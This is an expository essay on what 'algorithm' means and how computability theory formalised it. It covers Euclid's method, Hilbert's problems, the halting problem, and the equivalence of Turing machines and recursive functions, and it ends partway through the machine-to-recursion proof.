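# What "algorithm" means, and why computability theory formalised the notion instead of defining it

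## What people mean by an algorithm

An algorithm, in the ordinary technical sense, is a step-by-step method for getting from some starting data to a result, with instructions so exact that a person can follow them with pencil and paper and without any ingenuity. Long division is an algorithm, and so is column addition as taught in school. People invented and taught such methods for more than two thousand years without an exact account of what an algorithm is. In the 1930s a few logicians set out to prove that certain problems have no algorithm, and for that purpose they replaced the informal notion with mathematically defined models, such as Alan Turing's machines. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these models can compute every function that has an algorithm. Logicians now largely agree on which functions have algorithms, but they have no agreed definition of an algorithm itself.

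The stock example is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers exactly. It stands in Book VII of the *Elements*, from about 300 BC. Take 1071 and 462. Divide the larger by the smaller and keep the remainder, then divide the old divisor by that remainder, and go on until nothing is left over:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
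- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

After three divisions, the last divisor, 21, is the answer. The method works because 147 is 1071 minus two 462s, so any number that divides 1071 and 462 also divides 147, and any number that divides 462 and 147 also divides 1071. Each line therefore has the same common divisors as the next. The method stops because the remainders are whole numbers that shrink every time, so they must eventually reach zero.

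Euclid's own version uses subtraction where the modern one uses division. It repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. With 1071 and 462, the 1071 drops to 609 and then 147, the 462 drops to 315, 168 and then 21, and six subtractions of 21 bring the 147 down to 21. This gives the same answer in eleven subtractions.

In mathematics, a *function* is only the correspondence between inputs and outputs: 21 goes with 1071 and 462, 17 goes with 544 and 119, and so on for every pair of positive whole numbers. It doesn't include the method for finding the output. Factoring would also give 21, since 1071 is 3 × 3 × 7 × 17, 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, and the factors they share are 3 × 7. So at least three methods compute this one function.

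A *program* is different again. Donald Knuth, in *The Art of Computer Programming*, the standard reference work on algorithms, uses the word for the expression of a method in a computer language. In Python the division method comes out like this:

```
def gcd(m, n):
    while n != 0:
        m, n = n, m % n
    return m
```

Someone who wrote it in another language would have a second program and the same method.

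Logicians call a question *extensional* if it concerns only which outputs go with which inputs, and *intensional* if it concerns how the outputs are produced, including the steps, their order and their number. Dividing, subtracting and factoring are extensionally alike, but they differ intensionally because one needs three steps where another needs eleven. People disagree about whether the division and subtraction versions are two algorithms or one algorithm at two levels of detail, which is also an intensional question.

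Some procedures give an answer for certain inputs and none for others. Given 5 and 0, the subtraction method never stops, because taking 0 from 5 leaves 5 and the two numbers never become equal. A function that may have no value for some inputs is a *partial function*, so the subtraction method computes a partial function once zero is allowed as an input. The Python program returns 5 for 5 and 0. The two methods agree on all positive whole numbers but can differ when an input is zero, so whether they compute "the same function" depends on which inputs are allowed.

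People who calculate on paper work with symbols that stand for numbers. The same number can be written as 1071 in decimal notation, as 10000101111 in binary, or as a row of 1071 strokes. A rule for turning numbers or other objects into strings of symbols is an *encoding*, and methods depend on it, since long division is useless on a row of strokes. Encodings can also turn symbols into numbers. The American logician Alonzo Church used one in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936) to treat questions about formulas as questions about whole numbers. He assigned a number to each symbol, then combined these into a single number for the whole formula by using them as exponents on the successive primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. The letter *a*, whose number is 17, becomes as a one-letter formula 2 to the power 17, or 131,072. Church pointed out that there is an effective method for getting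 from formula to number and back. Without a requirement like this, an encoding could already contain the answer to the problem. Suppose someone wrote a star in front of every pair of numbers that share a divisor larger than 1. Testing for a shared divisor would then take one glance, but only because the person who wrote the star had already done the calculation.

### The word

Algorithms are much older than the word, which comes from the name of the Persian author Muḥammad ibn Mūsā al-Khwārizmī, who wrote around 825. His last name means "from Khwārizm", a region south of the Aral Sea. In its older form, "algorism", the word meant doing arithmetic with Arabic numerals. Medieval algorists calculated this way, while abacists used the abacus. By the Renaissance people had forgotten the word's origin, and some derived it from a King Algor of Castile. Knuth, who tells this history, quotes a German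 mathematical dictionary of 1747 that still applied *Algorithmus* to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 1950 people most often associated "algorithm" with Euclid's method, though *Webster's New World Dictionary* still listed only "algorism" in 1957.

Church used "algorithm" freely in his 1936 paper, but it was not yet the usual term among the founders of computability theory. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, credits its systematic use to the Russian school, which included Andrei Markov the younger and Andrei Kolmogorov. These mathematicians used the word in their titles, as in Markov's monograph on the theory of algorithms and Kolmogorov and Uspenskii's *On the definition of an algorithm* (1958). Computer science then adopted the word and named a subfield after it.

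In the last couple of decades the word has spread again, to machine-learning models and the systems online platforms use to choose what people watch and read. Most people now meet this sense first. NPR's *How 'algorithm' got its name from a 9th-century Persian mathematician* (2026) noted that the word occurs 19 times in Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which is about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Seiller thinks the mathematical and computing senses are fundamentally the same, and that the apparent differences come from how people physically implement algorithms. But even the older, step-by-step idea has not had a single settled use. *On Algorithms, Effective Procedures, and Their Definitions* (*Philosophia Mathematica*, 2023) finds contrasting conceptions of it in logic, computer science and numerical analysis.

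### The informal accounts

Logicians usually speak of an *effective* method or procedure, and they mean something narrower than "a method that works". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions:

1. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each written with finitely many symbols.
2. If someone carries it out without error, it produces the result in a finite number of steps.
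3. A human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment beyond paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity of that person.

A function is *effectively calculable* if one can, in principle, obtain its values by such a method. The method need not be practical. For example, one can test whether a formula of propositional logic is true in every case by writing out a table with a row for each combination of true and false among its variables. Anyone can do this by rote, and the method still counts when a formula has thirty variables and the table needs more than a billion rows.

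The fourth condition distinguishes an algorithm from a mere plan of attack, but according to the encyclopedia it has not been analysed. Long division shows the problem. A pupil guesses each digit of the quotient, and a practised pupil guesses well. If the pupil were instead told to try 9, then 8, then 7, and so on, nobody would say the method took ingenuity. But the condition doesn't help us find where skill turned into rote, because it assumes we can already tell them apart.

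Knuth's list is the one most programmers know. In Knuth's account, an algorithm is a finite set of rules for solving a type of problem, and it has five features. It is finite, so it always ends after some number of steps. It is definite, so each step must be "precisely defined". It has zero or more inputs and at least one output. It is also effective, meaning that its operations are "sufficiently basic" for someone to do them exactly, in a finite time, with pencil and paper.

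Knuth shows that definiteness is harder to achieve than it looks. "Divide *m* by *n* and let *r* be the remainder" is clear for positive whole numbers, but people disagree about what a remainder is for other numbers. Programming languages differ too, and the remainder of −8 divided by 3 is 1 in Python and −2 in C. Knuth also doesn't count cooking recipes as algorithms, since "add a dash of salt" leaves open where the salt should go, although a software engineer whom NPR asked to explain the word used a cake mix as the example. Knuth grants that "toss lightly until mixture is crumbly" is perfectly adequate for a trained chef, which makes exactness depend on who is reading. The philosopher William Rapaport builds that dependence into his definition, in which each statement must be unambiguous *for a given executor*, who knows how to carry it out. I think this is better because it makes the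 dependence explicit, but it leaves open what counts as knowing how.

In *A Specification's Realm*, Marron and Harel (2025) collect this definition and half a dozen others, and observe that all of them leave implicit what the executor must already know. One of their examples is a violin maker's instructions for drawing the instrument's outline, which omit some lengths because these follow from where neighbouring arcs meet.

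The requirement that steps be "sufficiently basic" has its own problem. Knuth's example of a step that fails it is an instruction to jump to a certain line if 4 is the largest *n* for which three *n*th powers of positive whole numbers can add up to another *n*th power. He says the step would become effective once someone found an algorithm that decides whether this is true. But the answer never changes, so the step has the same effect in every run as either "jump" or "carry on". Both are basic instructions, though a person may not know which one matches. The step therefore fails if the test is whether someone can follow it, but it has a trivial equivalent if only results matter.

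None of this rules out a single large step, such as "write down the greatest common divisor". Kolmogorov's *On the Notion of Algorithm* (1953), the abstract of a talk he gave in Moscow, divides the process into separate steps "of apriori bounded complexity", each of which works only on a limited "active part" of the current state. (Vladimir Uspensky wrote the abstract, according to *Reversify any sequential algorithm* (2021).) The limit on a step is set in advance for all inputs, so the work in one step cannot grow with the problem. It is hard to decide how to measure that work. Dividing one hundred-digit number by another takes far more pencil strokes than dividing 147 by 21, so if strokes are the measure, neither Euclid's division nor his subtraction is a legitimate single step. Counting each operation as one unit means deciding beforehand which operations are elementary. *Reversify any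 sequential algorithm* calls the constraint "somewhat vague" and prefers to speak of bounded resources, a phrase it admits is still informal.

In the more recent philosophical literature, Hill's *What an Algorithm Is* (2016) proposes that an algorithm is "a finite, abstract, effective, compound control structure, imperatively given", and a fuller version adds that it accomplishes a purpose under given provisions. "Imperatively given" means that it consists of commands, and "control structure" covers the arrangement of the steps, such as which one to repeat and when to stop. It is "abstract" because, for Hill, neither the written text nor the process of carrying it out is the algorithm itself. This fits the way people talk about Euclid's method as one thing that has survived many languages and notations. But the definition takes "effective" as given, and effectiveness was what needed explaining.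 The logician Yiannis Moschovakis, in *On defining “algorithm”*, rates it the hardest feature of algorithms to make precise in a general way.

These accounts are good enough to sort most cases, and where they conflict one can see why. In Book X Euclid applies the subtraction method to lengths. Subtracting the side of a square from its diagonal, and then subtracting the remainder from the side, leaves the side and diagonal of a smaller square. Two more subtractions give a still smaller square, and the process never ends. Knuth calls a procedure that may fail to terminate a "computational method" rather than an algorithm. Kolmogorov allows an algorithmic process to continue indefinitely, and gives each algorithm a "domain of applicability" on which it yields solutions. A platform's recommendation system raises the same question of whether a process that never ends is an algorithm. Each ranking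 may be arithmetic that a very patient person could do by rote, but the system as a whole keeps taking in clicks and never finishes. Knuth also classes processes that keep interacting with their surroundings as computational methods.

Markov (1958), in *The Theory of Algorithms*, gives an informal description much like the others, with Euclid's method as the typical example, and remarks that it "does not pretend to mathematical preciseness". He observes that mathematicians needed nothing more precise as long as they used the word only to claim that a problem had an algorithm and to present it. Anyone who doubted the claim could try the method.

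Church needed more, but his description was circular. In the 1936 paper, an algorithm for a function is a method that yields, for any given *n*, a sequence of expressions, each effectively calculable from *n* and the expressions before it, until it becomes "effectively known" that the sequence has ended. This uses "effectively calculable", the phrase Church wanted to define, to describe the individual steps. He therefore gave the phrase a mathematical definition there as well. He wrote in a footnote that without this interpretation or something like it, it is difficult to see how the notion of an algorithm could have "any exact meaning at all".

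## Why proving that no method exists needs a precise notion

Markov observed that an informal idea of an algorithm is enough for anyone who has found one. Suppose someone wants to know whether an equation in one unknown, such as x³ − 7x + 6 = 0, has a whole-number solution. Any solution must divide 6, because x divides both of the other terms, so it is enough to try 1, 2, 3, 6 and their negatives. Here 1, 2 and −3 work. Readers can see that this is a method and that it always ends.

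Equations with several unknowns are much harder. Mathematicians call a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients *Diophantine* when they want whole-number solutions. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert presented a list of 23 open problems. In the tenth, he asked for a process that would determine "by a finite number of operations" whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution.

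Half of such a process is easy to find. A search can try all combinations of small numbers, then of larger ones, and so on. It will find a solution if the equation has one. Otherwise it runs forever without ever showing that there is none. Even when a solution exists, the search can take a long time. Apart from the obvious solutions with y = 0, the smallest positive x that satisfies x² − 61y² = 1 is 1,766,319,049.

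In *Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, Yuri Matiyasevich points out that Hilbert's vague wording would have done no harm if the process he asked for had existed. But if no such process exists, a proof must show that every candidate fails, including the ones nobody has thought of. Matiyasevich concludes that proving this, or even stating it rigorously, requires a definition of an algorithm.

Mathematicians had proved impossibility results before, and Hilbert mentioned some in the same lecture, including the squaring of the circle. But those problems specified the permitted tools. Starting from a length of 1, a ruler and compass can construct only lengths that come from whole numbers by arithmetic and square roots. The length needed to square the circle is not among them, so no construction works. Such results hold only for the specified tools. For example, ruler and compass cannot trisect every angle,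 but a ruler with two marks on it can. Hilbert's tenth problem allowed any process, so there was no list of tools to reason about. The American logician Martin Davis observes in *Hilbert's Tenth Problem is Unsolvable* (1973) that the methods for proving that no algorithm exists came later.

A proof that no algorithm exists needs slightly less than a definition of an algorithm. The proof that the circle cannot be squared needs only a limit on which lengths the tools can produce, and doesn't compare one construction with another. Similarly, it is enough to define exactly a class of functions that includes every function an algorithm can compute, and then show that the function in question lies outside it. Moschovakis can therefore say that the Church–Turing thesis avoids defining algorithms, and that a precise definition of them is "almost certainly irrelevant" to results of this kind about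 whole numbers.

### The decision problem

Matiyasevich finds no direct influence of the tenth problem on the definitions of the 1930s. The need for them came from logic. First-order logic is a formal language with symbols for "and", "not", "if", "for every" and "there is", and for properties and relations. A formula is *valid* if it is true under every reading of those properties and relations. "If there is someone whom everyone likes, then everyone likes someone" is valid because it is true whatever "likes" means. The converse is not valid, because it is false for two people who each like only themselves.

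In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked in a textbook for a procedure that decides, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula is valid. They called this decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*, the main problem of mathematical logic. It matters because a statement follows from a finite set of axioms exactly when the formula "if the axioms, then the statement" is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) explains that a solution would let people settle by rote whether an open conjecture follows from a strong enough theory, such as a version of set theory with finitely many axioms.

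As with equations, there is a procedure that works when the answer is yes. Kurt Gödel proved that every valid formula has a formal proof, so a systematic search through all proofs will eventually find that proof. If the formula is not valid, the search never ends. The truth tables that work for propositional logic don't help, because a first-order formula has infinitely many interpretations.

Hilbert and Ackermann expected a solution, and logicians had already found procedures for special cases, such as formulas that mention properties but not relations. Others were doubtful, including the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who said in 1929 that such a system of rules was "not to be expected", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Church–Turing thesis. But Hardy could not prove this, because nobody had an exact account of what counted as a procedure. Hilbert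 had said in 1917 that mathematicians ought to study "decidability by a finite number of operations".

### A first candidate

Logicians already had one exactly defined class of functions that people can calculate by rote. A definition by recursion gives a function's value at 0 and a rule for getting each later value from the one before. Addition comes from adding 1 repeatedly, with x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Multiplication comes from repeated addition, and powers from repeated multiplication. The functions built up in this way are the *primitive recursive functions*, and they include almost all the functions of ordinary mathematics. Calculating one always ends, because each repeated step is repeated a number of times that is known before the repetition starts.

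If these were all the effectively calculable functions, proving that a problem has no method would mean proving that the function that answers it is not primitive recursive. But in 1928 Ackermann published a function that anyone can calculate by rote and that is not primitive recursive. It has three inputs:

- φ(x, y, 0) = x + y
- φ(x, 0, n + 1) = 0 if n is 0, 1 if n is 1, and x if n is larger
- φ(x, y + 1, n + 1) = φ(x, φ(x, y, n + 1), n)

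The last input is the level. At level 0 the function adds x and y, at level 1 it multiplies them, at level 2 it raises x to the power y, and at level 3 it builds towers of powers. The calculation always ends, because each use of the last rule leads only to values at the same level with a smaller y and to values at the level below. When all three inputs are the same number, the values for 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 4, and the value for 3 is 3 to the power 7,625,597,484,987, which has about 3.6 trillion digits.

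A primitive recursive definition uses a fixed number of recursions, and roughly speaking, each recursion raises the growth rate by at most one level. Ackermann's function goes up a level each time its input increases by 1. Ackermann proved that, from some point on, his function is larger than any given primitive recursive function.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of the Ackermann and Péter functions*, Hilbert first described the Ackermann function in a 1925 lecture, while trying to prove the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the size of the set of real numbers. Textbooks sometimes simplify this history by presenting the function as the refutation of a proposed account of calculability. Still, after 1928 nobody could identify the effectively calculable functions with the primitive recursive ones.

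### The diagonal argument

Adding Ackermann's function to the basic functions and building again would still leave out some computable functions, for a reason unrelated to growth. Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the argument for primitive recursive functions in 1934, and it applies much more widely.

Suppose there is a list f₀, f₁, f₂, … of procedures, each of which takes a whole number and always halts with a whole number. Suppose also that the list is effective, meaning that a person given n can write out fₙ by rote. This is easy for the primitive recursive functions, because each definition is a finite text and we can put the texts in order. We can then define a new function, g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. If the list began with the four functions below, g would begin 2, 3, 5, 9.

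| n | fₙ(x) | fₙ(n) | g(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x + 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2x | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | x² | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2ˣ | 8 | 9 |

The function g differs from every fₙ at n, so it is not on the list. But anyone can calculate g(n) by writing out the nth procedure, running it on n and adding 1. This always ends, because every procedure on the list always halts. Adding g to the list produces a new list, and the same construction gives a function missing from that one.

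So an effective list of always-halting procedures leaves out some function that has an effective method. The same goes for a programming language in which every program halts, provided one can check by rote whether a text is a program in it. The argument doesn't rely on a formal definition of "effective", because it requires only that people recognise the method for g as a method.

The solution is to allow procedures that may never halt. The usual addition is *unbounded search*, which tests 0, 1, 2 and so on until some condition holds, with no limit set in advance. Let p₀, p₁, p₂, … be an effective list of all programs of this wider kind, and define d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1. A person can still calculate d by rote wherever it has a value, and this time some program on the list, say pⱼ, does compute it. Then pⱼ(j) is d(j), but d(j) is defined as pⱼ(j) + 1, so d(j) has no value, since otherwise it would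 equal d(j) + 1.

This would be a contradiction if d(j) were a number, but d has no value at j. Running program j on input j means looking up program j and running it on j, which means looking it up again, and so on without end. The same argument that shows every list of always-halting procedures is incomplete shows here only that program j does not halt on input j.

No program can determine which programs always halt. If one could, we could use it to pick those programs out of the wider list, which would give an effective list of always-halting programs. We could then define g from this list as before. Some always-halting program would compute g, so it would be on the list. But g differs from every function computed by a program on the list, which is a contradiction.

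### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to decide, given any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. A program is a text, and one can encode any text as an input, so a program can take any program as input, including itself. The standard proof that no program solves the halting problem goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a program H does solve it. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always halts, with the output "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it doesn't.
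2. Use H to write another program, Q. Given the text of a program p, Q runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. If the output is "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If the output is "no", Q halts.
3. Now run Q on its own text.
4. If Q halts on its own text, then H's output was "yes", so Q went into an endless loop and did not halt.
5. If Q does not halt on its own text, then H's output was "no", so Q halted.
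6. Both cases are contradictory. Everything in Q apart from H is routine, so H cannot exist.

Many particular cases are still easy. If a running program returns to exactly the same state, with the same memory and next instruction, it will repeat itself forever, so anyone who notices the repetition knows that it will never halt. Programs that run on without repeating a state are harder. A program that searches larger and larger positive whole numbers for a solution to x² = 2y² never repeats a state and never halts, but people know that it never halts only because they have a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational.

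Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) show in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that Turing's paper contains neither the problem nor the proof above. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a real number, and he called a machine *circle-free* if it prints infinitely many digits. He proved with a diagonal argument that no machine can pick out the circle-free ones. If one could, another machine could list them and print, as its own nth digit, the opposite of the nth digit of the nth machine. This new machine would be circle-free, but its digits would differ from those of every machine on the list, which should contain all circle-free machines.

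Turing then showed that no machine can decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0. Suppose there were such a deciding machine. To find out whether a machine M prints infinitely many 0s, we would make versions of M that print a different mark in place of the first 0, the first two 0s, and so on. A second machine would use the deciding machine to test these versions in turn, and would print a 0 only if it found one that never prints a 0. M prints infinitely many 0s exactly when the second machine never prints a 0, which the deciding machine could determine. The same method works for 1s, so we could identify the circle-free machines, which is impossible.

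The American logician Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the printing and halting problems are nearly the same. One can change a program so that it halts when it prints a certain symbol, or so that it prints the symbol just before it halts.

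### Back to Hilbert's problems

Turing used *reduction* to prove that the decision problem has no solution. Reduction means showing that solving one problem would also solve another that is known to be unsolvable. For each machine, Turing showed how to write a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. A machine that decided which formulas are provable would therefore solve the printing problem, which no machine can solve. Church had published the same result a few months earlier, using a different model of computation.

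The tenth problem took until 1970 to settle, because equations look much less like programs than logical formulas do. The proof depends on treating an equation as a description of a set of numbers. For example, a = (x + 1)(y + 1) has a solution in positive whole numbers x and y exactly when a is composite, as 15 is. In the early 1950s Davis conjectured that an equation can describe, in this way, any set of whole numbers that a program can list. Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved a weaker version, in which the unknowns may also appear as exponents, and Matiyasevich supplied the last step in January 1970. In *Hilbert's Tenth Problem and Paradigms of Computation*, Matiyasevich describes the result as the equivalence of a seemingly narrow notion from number theory and a very general one from computability theory.

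For any program, a second program can list the inputs on which the first one halts, by running it on more and more inputs for more and more steps. So for each program there is a Diophantine equation, with the program's input as one of its terms, that has a solution exactly when the program halts on that input. A program that could decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution would therefore solve the halting problem.

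### Defining and formalising

All these theorems are about programs, Turing machines or recursive functions, but Hilbert had asked for a process, and Hilbert and Ackermann for a procedure, without mentioning machines. Davis's exposition of the tenth problem shows how the theorems apply to such questions. Davis proves that a certain function is not recursive, and that a method for testing equations would make it possible to compute that function. Davis then adds that "the recursive functions are just those for which a computing algorithm exists", and concludes that there is no such method. Everything before that remark is ordinary mathematical proof, but the remark connects a formal class of functions with the informal notion of an algorithm.

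A definition gives a word's meaning in terms that people already understand. Once someone has defined a prime as a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide, there is no further question of whether the definition picks out the real primes. To *formalise* a notion is to take a word that people already use without an exact meaning, supply an exact predicate, and claim that the two apply to the same cases. This claim can be false even when the predicate is exact. Someone in 1927 might have formalised "effectively calculable" as "primitive recursive". The predicate would have been exact, but the claim would have been false, because Ackermann's function is effectively calculable and not primitive recursive.

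The formal term *computable* replaced the informal *effectively calculable*. A function is computable if some Turing machine computes it or, equivalently, if it is recursive. The Church–Turing thesis is that every effectively calculable function is computable. The converse is easy to show, because a Turing machine's program is a finite list of exact instructions that a person with enough paper and time can follow without ingenuity.

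In 1936 Church defined the effectively calculable functions of positive whole numbers as the recursive ones. The logician Emil Post objected the same year that this identification was a working hypothesis, and that masking it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Post was right. Church himself gave reasons for thinking the definition general enough, which a pure stipulation would not need. A pure stipulation also could not settle the decision problem, because "there is no effective method" would then mean only "there is no Turing machine", and Hilbert and Ackermann's question would still be open.

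Suppose there were an effective method for deciding whether first-order formulas are valid. By the Church-Turing thesis, some Turing machine could do the same job. Turing proved that none can, so there is no such method. Arguments of this form need the thesis, but a positive result can be proved without it. Logicians often describe a method informally and conclude "by Church's thesis" that a program exists, but this only saves them the work of writing the program.

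If someone discovered a pencil-and-paper method for solving a problem that no Turing machine can solve, the theorems about machines would remain true, but the conclusions about methods would no longer follow. Hilbert and Ackermann seem to have accepted those conclusions, because in the 1938 edition of their textbook they removed the sentence in which they had predicted a computational treatment of logical formulas.

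### What "computable" leaves out

To call a function computable is to assert only that a program for it exists. Nobody has to know which program it is. Take P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which was still open in late November 2026. Let c be the function whose value is 1 for every input if the answer is yes, and 0 for every input if the answer is no. One short program always prints 1, and another always prints 0. One of the two computes c, so c is computable, though nobody can tell which program is the right one. (Intuitionists, who accept an "either–or" statement only when they can prove one side of it, would not accept this argument.)

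For the same reason, any single yes-or-no question is decidable in the formal sense, and so is any finite list of them, because some program prints the correct answers. A problem can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases. As Davis notes, the 1970 theorem therefore gives no information about whether any particular equation has a solution. For each equation, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, but no single program is correct for all of them.

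## How the formal models are defined and proved equivalent

Turing machines provably compute exactly the recursive functions, although the two definitions appear to have little in common. One describes a head moving along a tape, and the other describes ways of building functions out of simpler ones.

### Turing machines

A Turing machine works on a tape, which is a row of cells that is infinite in both directions. Each cell is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. A single symbol, the stroke (written 1), is enough to compute every computable function. The machine's head stands on one cell, and the machine is in one of finitely many states, which work like the line numbers of a program. The current state and the contents of the cell under the head determine what the head writes there, whether it then moves one cell left, one cell right or stays, and which state comes next. The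 table of these instructions is the machine's program. The machine halts when it reaches a special state that has no instructions.

Machines that compute functions of whole numbers need a convention for inputs and outputs. A row of n + 1 strokes stands for n, so that 0 is still marked on the tape, and a single blank separates one input from the next. The machine starts on the leftmost stroke, with the rest of the tape blank. If it halts, its output is the number of strokes on the tape, less one (a blank tape also counts as 0). If it never halts, the function has no value for that input.

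Here is a complete program with one working state, A:

| State | Symbol under the head | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | right | A |
| A | blank | 1 | stay | halt |

On the input 111, which stands for 2, the head passes over the three strokes, reaches the blank after them and writes a fourth stroke there. The result, 1111, stands for 3. The machine adds one stroke to a row of any length in the same way, so it computes the function x + 1.

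### Recursive functions

The recursive functions start from three kinds of basic function. The zero function has the value 0 for every input, the successor function adds 1, and each projection picks out one of its inputs, as the function that takes (x, y, z) to y does. There are three ways to make new functions from old:

- Composition feeds the values of some functions into another, as in f(g₁(x), g₂(x)).
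- Primitive recursion defines a function h from f and g by h(x, 0) = f(x) and h(x, n + 1) = g(x, n, h(x, n)).
- Unbounded search takes a function f and gives the function whose value at x is the least y for which f(x, y) = 0. Logicians write this as μy[f(x, y) = 0].

A function is recursive if it can be built from the basic functions in finitely many such steps, and primitive recursive if it can be built this way without search. Schwarz (2025), in *Logic, Computability and Incompleteness*, credits Gödel and Kleene with the underlying idea that an algorithm breaks a function down into simpler functions combined by a few operations.

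Subtraction is a small example of a function defined by search. Let x − y be the least z for which the distance between x and y + z is 0. For 5 − 3, the search tries 0, 1 and 2, finds distances of 2, 1 and 0, and gives 2. For 3 − 5, the distances are 2, 3, 4 and so on, so the search never ends and the function has no value. The distance can be defined by primitive recursion alone. The predecessor function has the value 0 at 0 and n at n + 1. Applying it b times to a subtracts b from a, stopping at 0. Subtracting a from b and b from a in this way and adding the results gives the distance between them.

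Search tests y = 0, 1, 2, ... in order. If f(x, 0) has no value, the search never reaches 1, so μy[f(x, y) = 0] has no value even if f(x, 1) is 0.

### Lambda-definability

Church's model, the lambda calculus, has only expressions for functions and a rule for simplifying them, with no tape or numbers. The expression λx.M stands for the function whose value at x is M, and MN stands for M applied to N. The rule replaces (λx.M)N with the result of substituting N for x in M, after renaming any variables that would otherwise clash. Calculating means making such replacements until none is possible.

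The lambda calculus represents each number n by a numeral, an expression that applies a function n times. The numeral for 2 is λf.λx.f(f x), and the numeral for 3 is λf.λx.f(f(f x)). The expression λn.λf.λx.f(n f x) adds 1. Applying it to 2 gives λf.λx.f(2 f x). Since 2 f x simplifies to f(f x), the result is λf.λx.f(f(f x)), which is 3. A function is *lambda-definable* if some expression turns the numeral for each n into the numeral for the function's value at n.

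An expression often allows several replacements, and people may make them in different orders. Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936 that all orders that end give the same result. Some calculations never end. For example, (λx.x x)(λx.x x) turns into itself at every step.

### From recursive functions to machines

To show that every recursive function has a Turing machine that computes it, we can treat each block of strokes on the tape as a *register* holding one number. Xu, Zhang and Urban do this in *Mechanising Turing Machines and Computability Theory in Isabelle/HOL*, following a standard textbook by George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey. Programs that work on these registers need only three instructions: add 1 to a register; subtract 1 from a register, or jump to a given line if the register already holds 0; and jump to a given line.

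Each instruction becomes a short piece of a Turing machine's table. On the tape 111 11 1, for example, the registers hold 2, 1 and 0. To add 1 to the leftmost register, the head writes a stroke in the blank after its block, joining the first two blocks. It then erases the first stroke of the next block and writes one in the blank after that block, and does the same for the last block. The tape is now 1111 11 1, and the registers hold 3, 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 works in the opposite direction, and a jump only changes the state. Any one program uses a fixed number of registers, so a finite table can cover them all. In the version by Xu and colleagues, which counts registers from 0, adding 1 to register R uses 2R + 9 states, subtracting 1 uses 2R + 16, and a jump uses one.

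The rest is ordinary programming with registers. To clear a register, a program repeatedly takes 1 from it until it is empty. To copy A into an empty register B, a program repeatedly takes 1 from A and adds 1 to both B and a spare register C, until A is empty. Then it moves C back into A in the same way.

The basic functions have simple programs. The program for zero leaves its output register at 0, the program for successor adds 1 to its input, and the program for a projection copies one input to the output register. To compute the composition f(g₁(x), g₂(x)), a program makes copies of x, runs the programs for g₁ and g₂ in separate registers, copies their results into the input registers of f, and runs the program for f.

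For primitive recursion, the program keeps x and n, a counter i that starts at 0, and the latest value h.

1. Run f on x and store the result in h.
2. If n is 0, stop with the output h. Otherwise take 1 from n.
3. Run g on x, i and h, store the result in h, add 1 to i, and go back to line 2.

For the search μy[f(x, y) = 0], the program starts with y at 0.

1. Run f on x and y.
2. If the result is 0, stop with the output y.
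3. Otherwise clear the result, add 1 to y, and go back to line 1.

The program runs forever if it reaches a y for which computing f(x, y) never finishes, or if no y makes f(x, y) equal 0. These are exactly the cases in which the search has no value. Before a program halts, the last part of its table erases every block except the output. Every recursive function is built from the basic functions in finitely many steps, so some Turing machine computes it.

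### From machines to recursive functions

The proof in the other direction encodes a machine's situation as numbers. A blank counts as the digit 0 and a stroke as the digit 1. Let R be the binary number whose units digit is the cell under the head, with the cells to the right as its higher digits. Let L be the binary number made of the cells to the left, with the nearest one as its units digit. Both numbers are finite because only finitely many cells hold strokes. The state, L and R together determine everything the machine will do.

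Whether R is odd or even shows whether the head is on a stroke or a blank. If the head writes a symbol s and moves right, the cell it leaves becomes the nearest cell on the left, so

- L′ = 2L + s
- R′ = R halved and rounded down

If the machine writes s and moves left, the new L is half the old L, rounded down. The new R comes from changing the units digit of the old R to s, doubling the result, and adding the units digit of the old L.

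The stroke-adding machine, started on 111, goes through these stages. The parentheses mark the cell under the head.

| Step | Tape | State | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1)11 | A | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 1(1)1 | A | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 11(1) | A | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 111( ) | A | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 111(1) | halt | 7 | 1 |

In binary 7 is 111 and 1 is 1, so the final pair contains four strokes.

All of this arithmetic is primitive recursive. The remainder of n after division by 2 is 0 at 0, and at n + 1 it is 1 minus its value at n. Half of n, rounded down, is 0 at 0, and at n + 1 it is its value at n plus the remainder of n. The machine's table has finitely many rows, so one can write the next state, L and R as a finite list of cases. For the stroke-adding machine the list is very short. Write r for the remainder of R, and number the states 0 for A and 1 for halt. As long as the state is 0,

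- next state = 1 − r
- L′ = L + r(L + 1)
- R′ = r × (half of R) + (1 − r)(R + 1)

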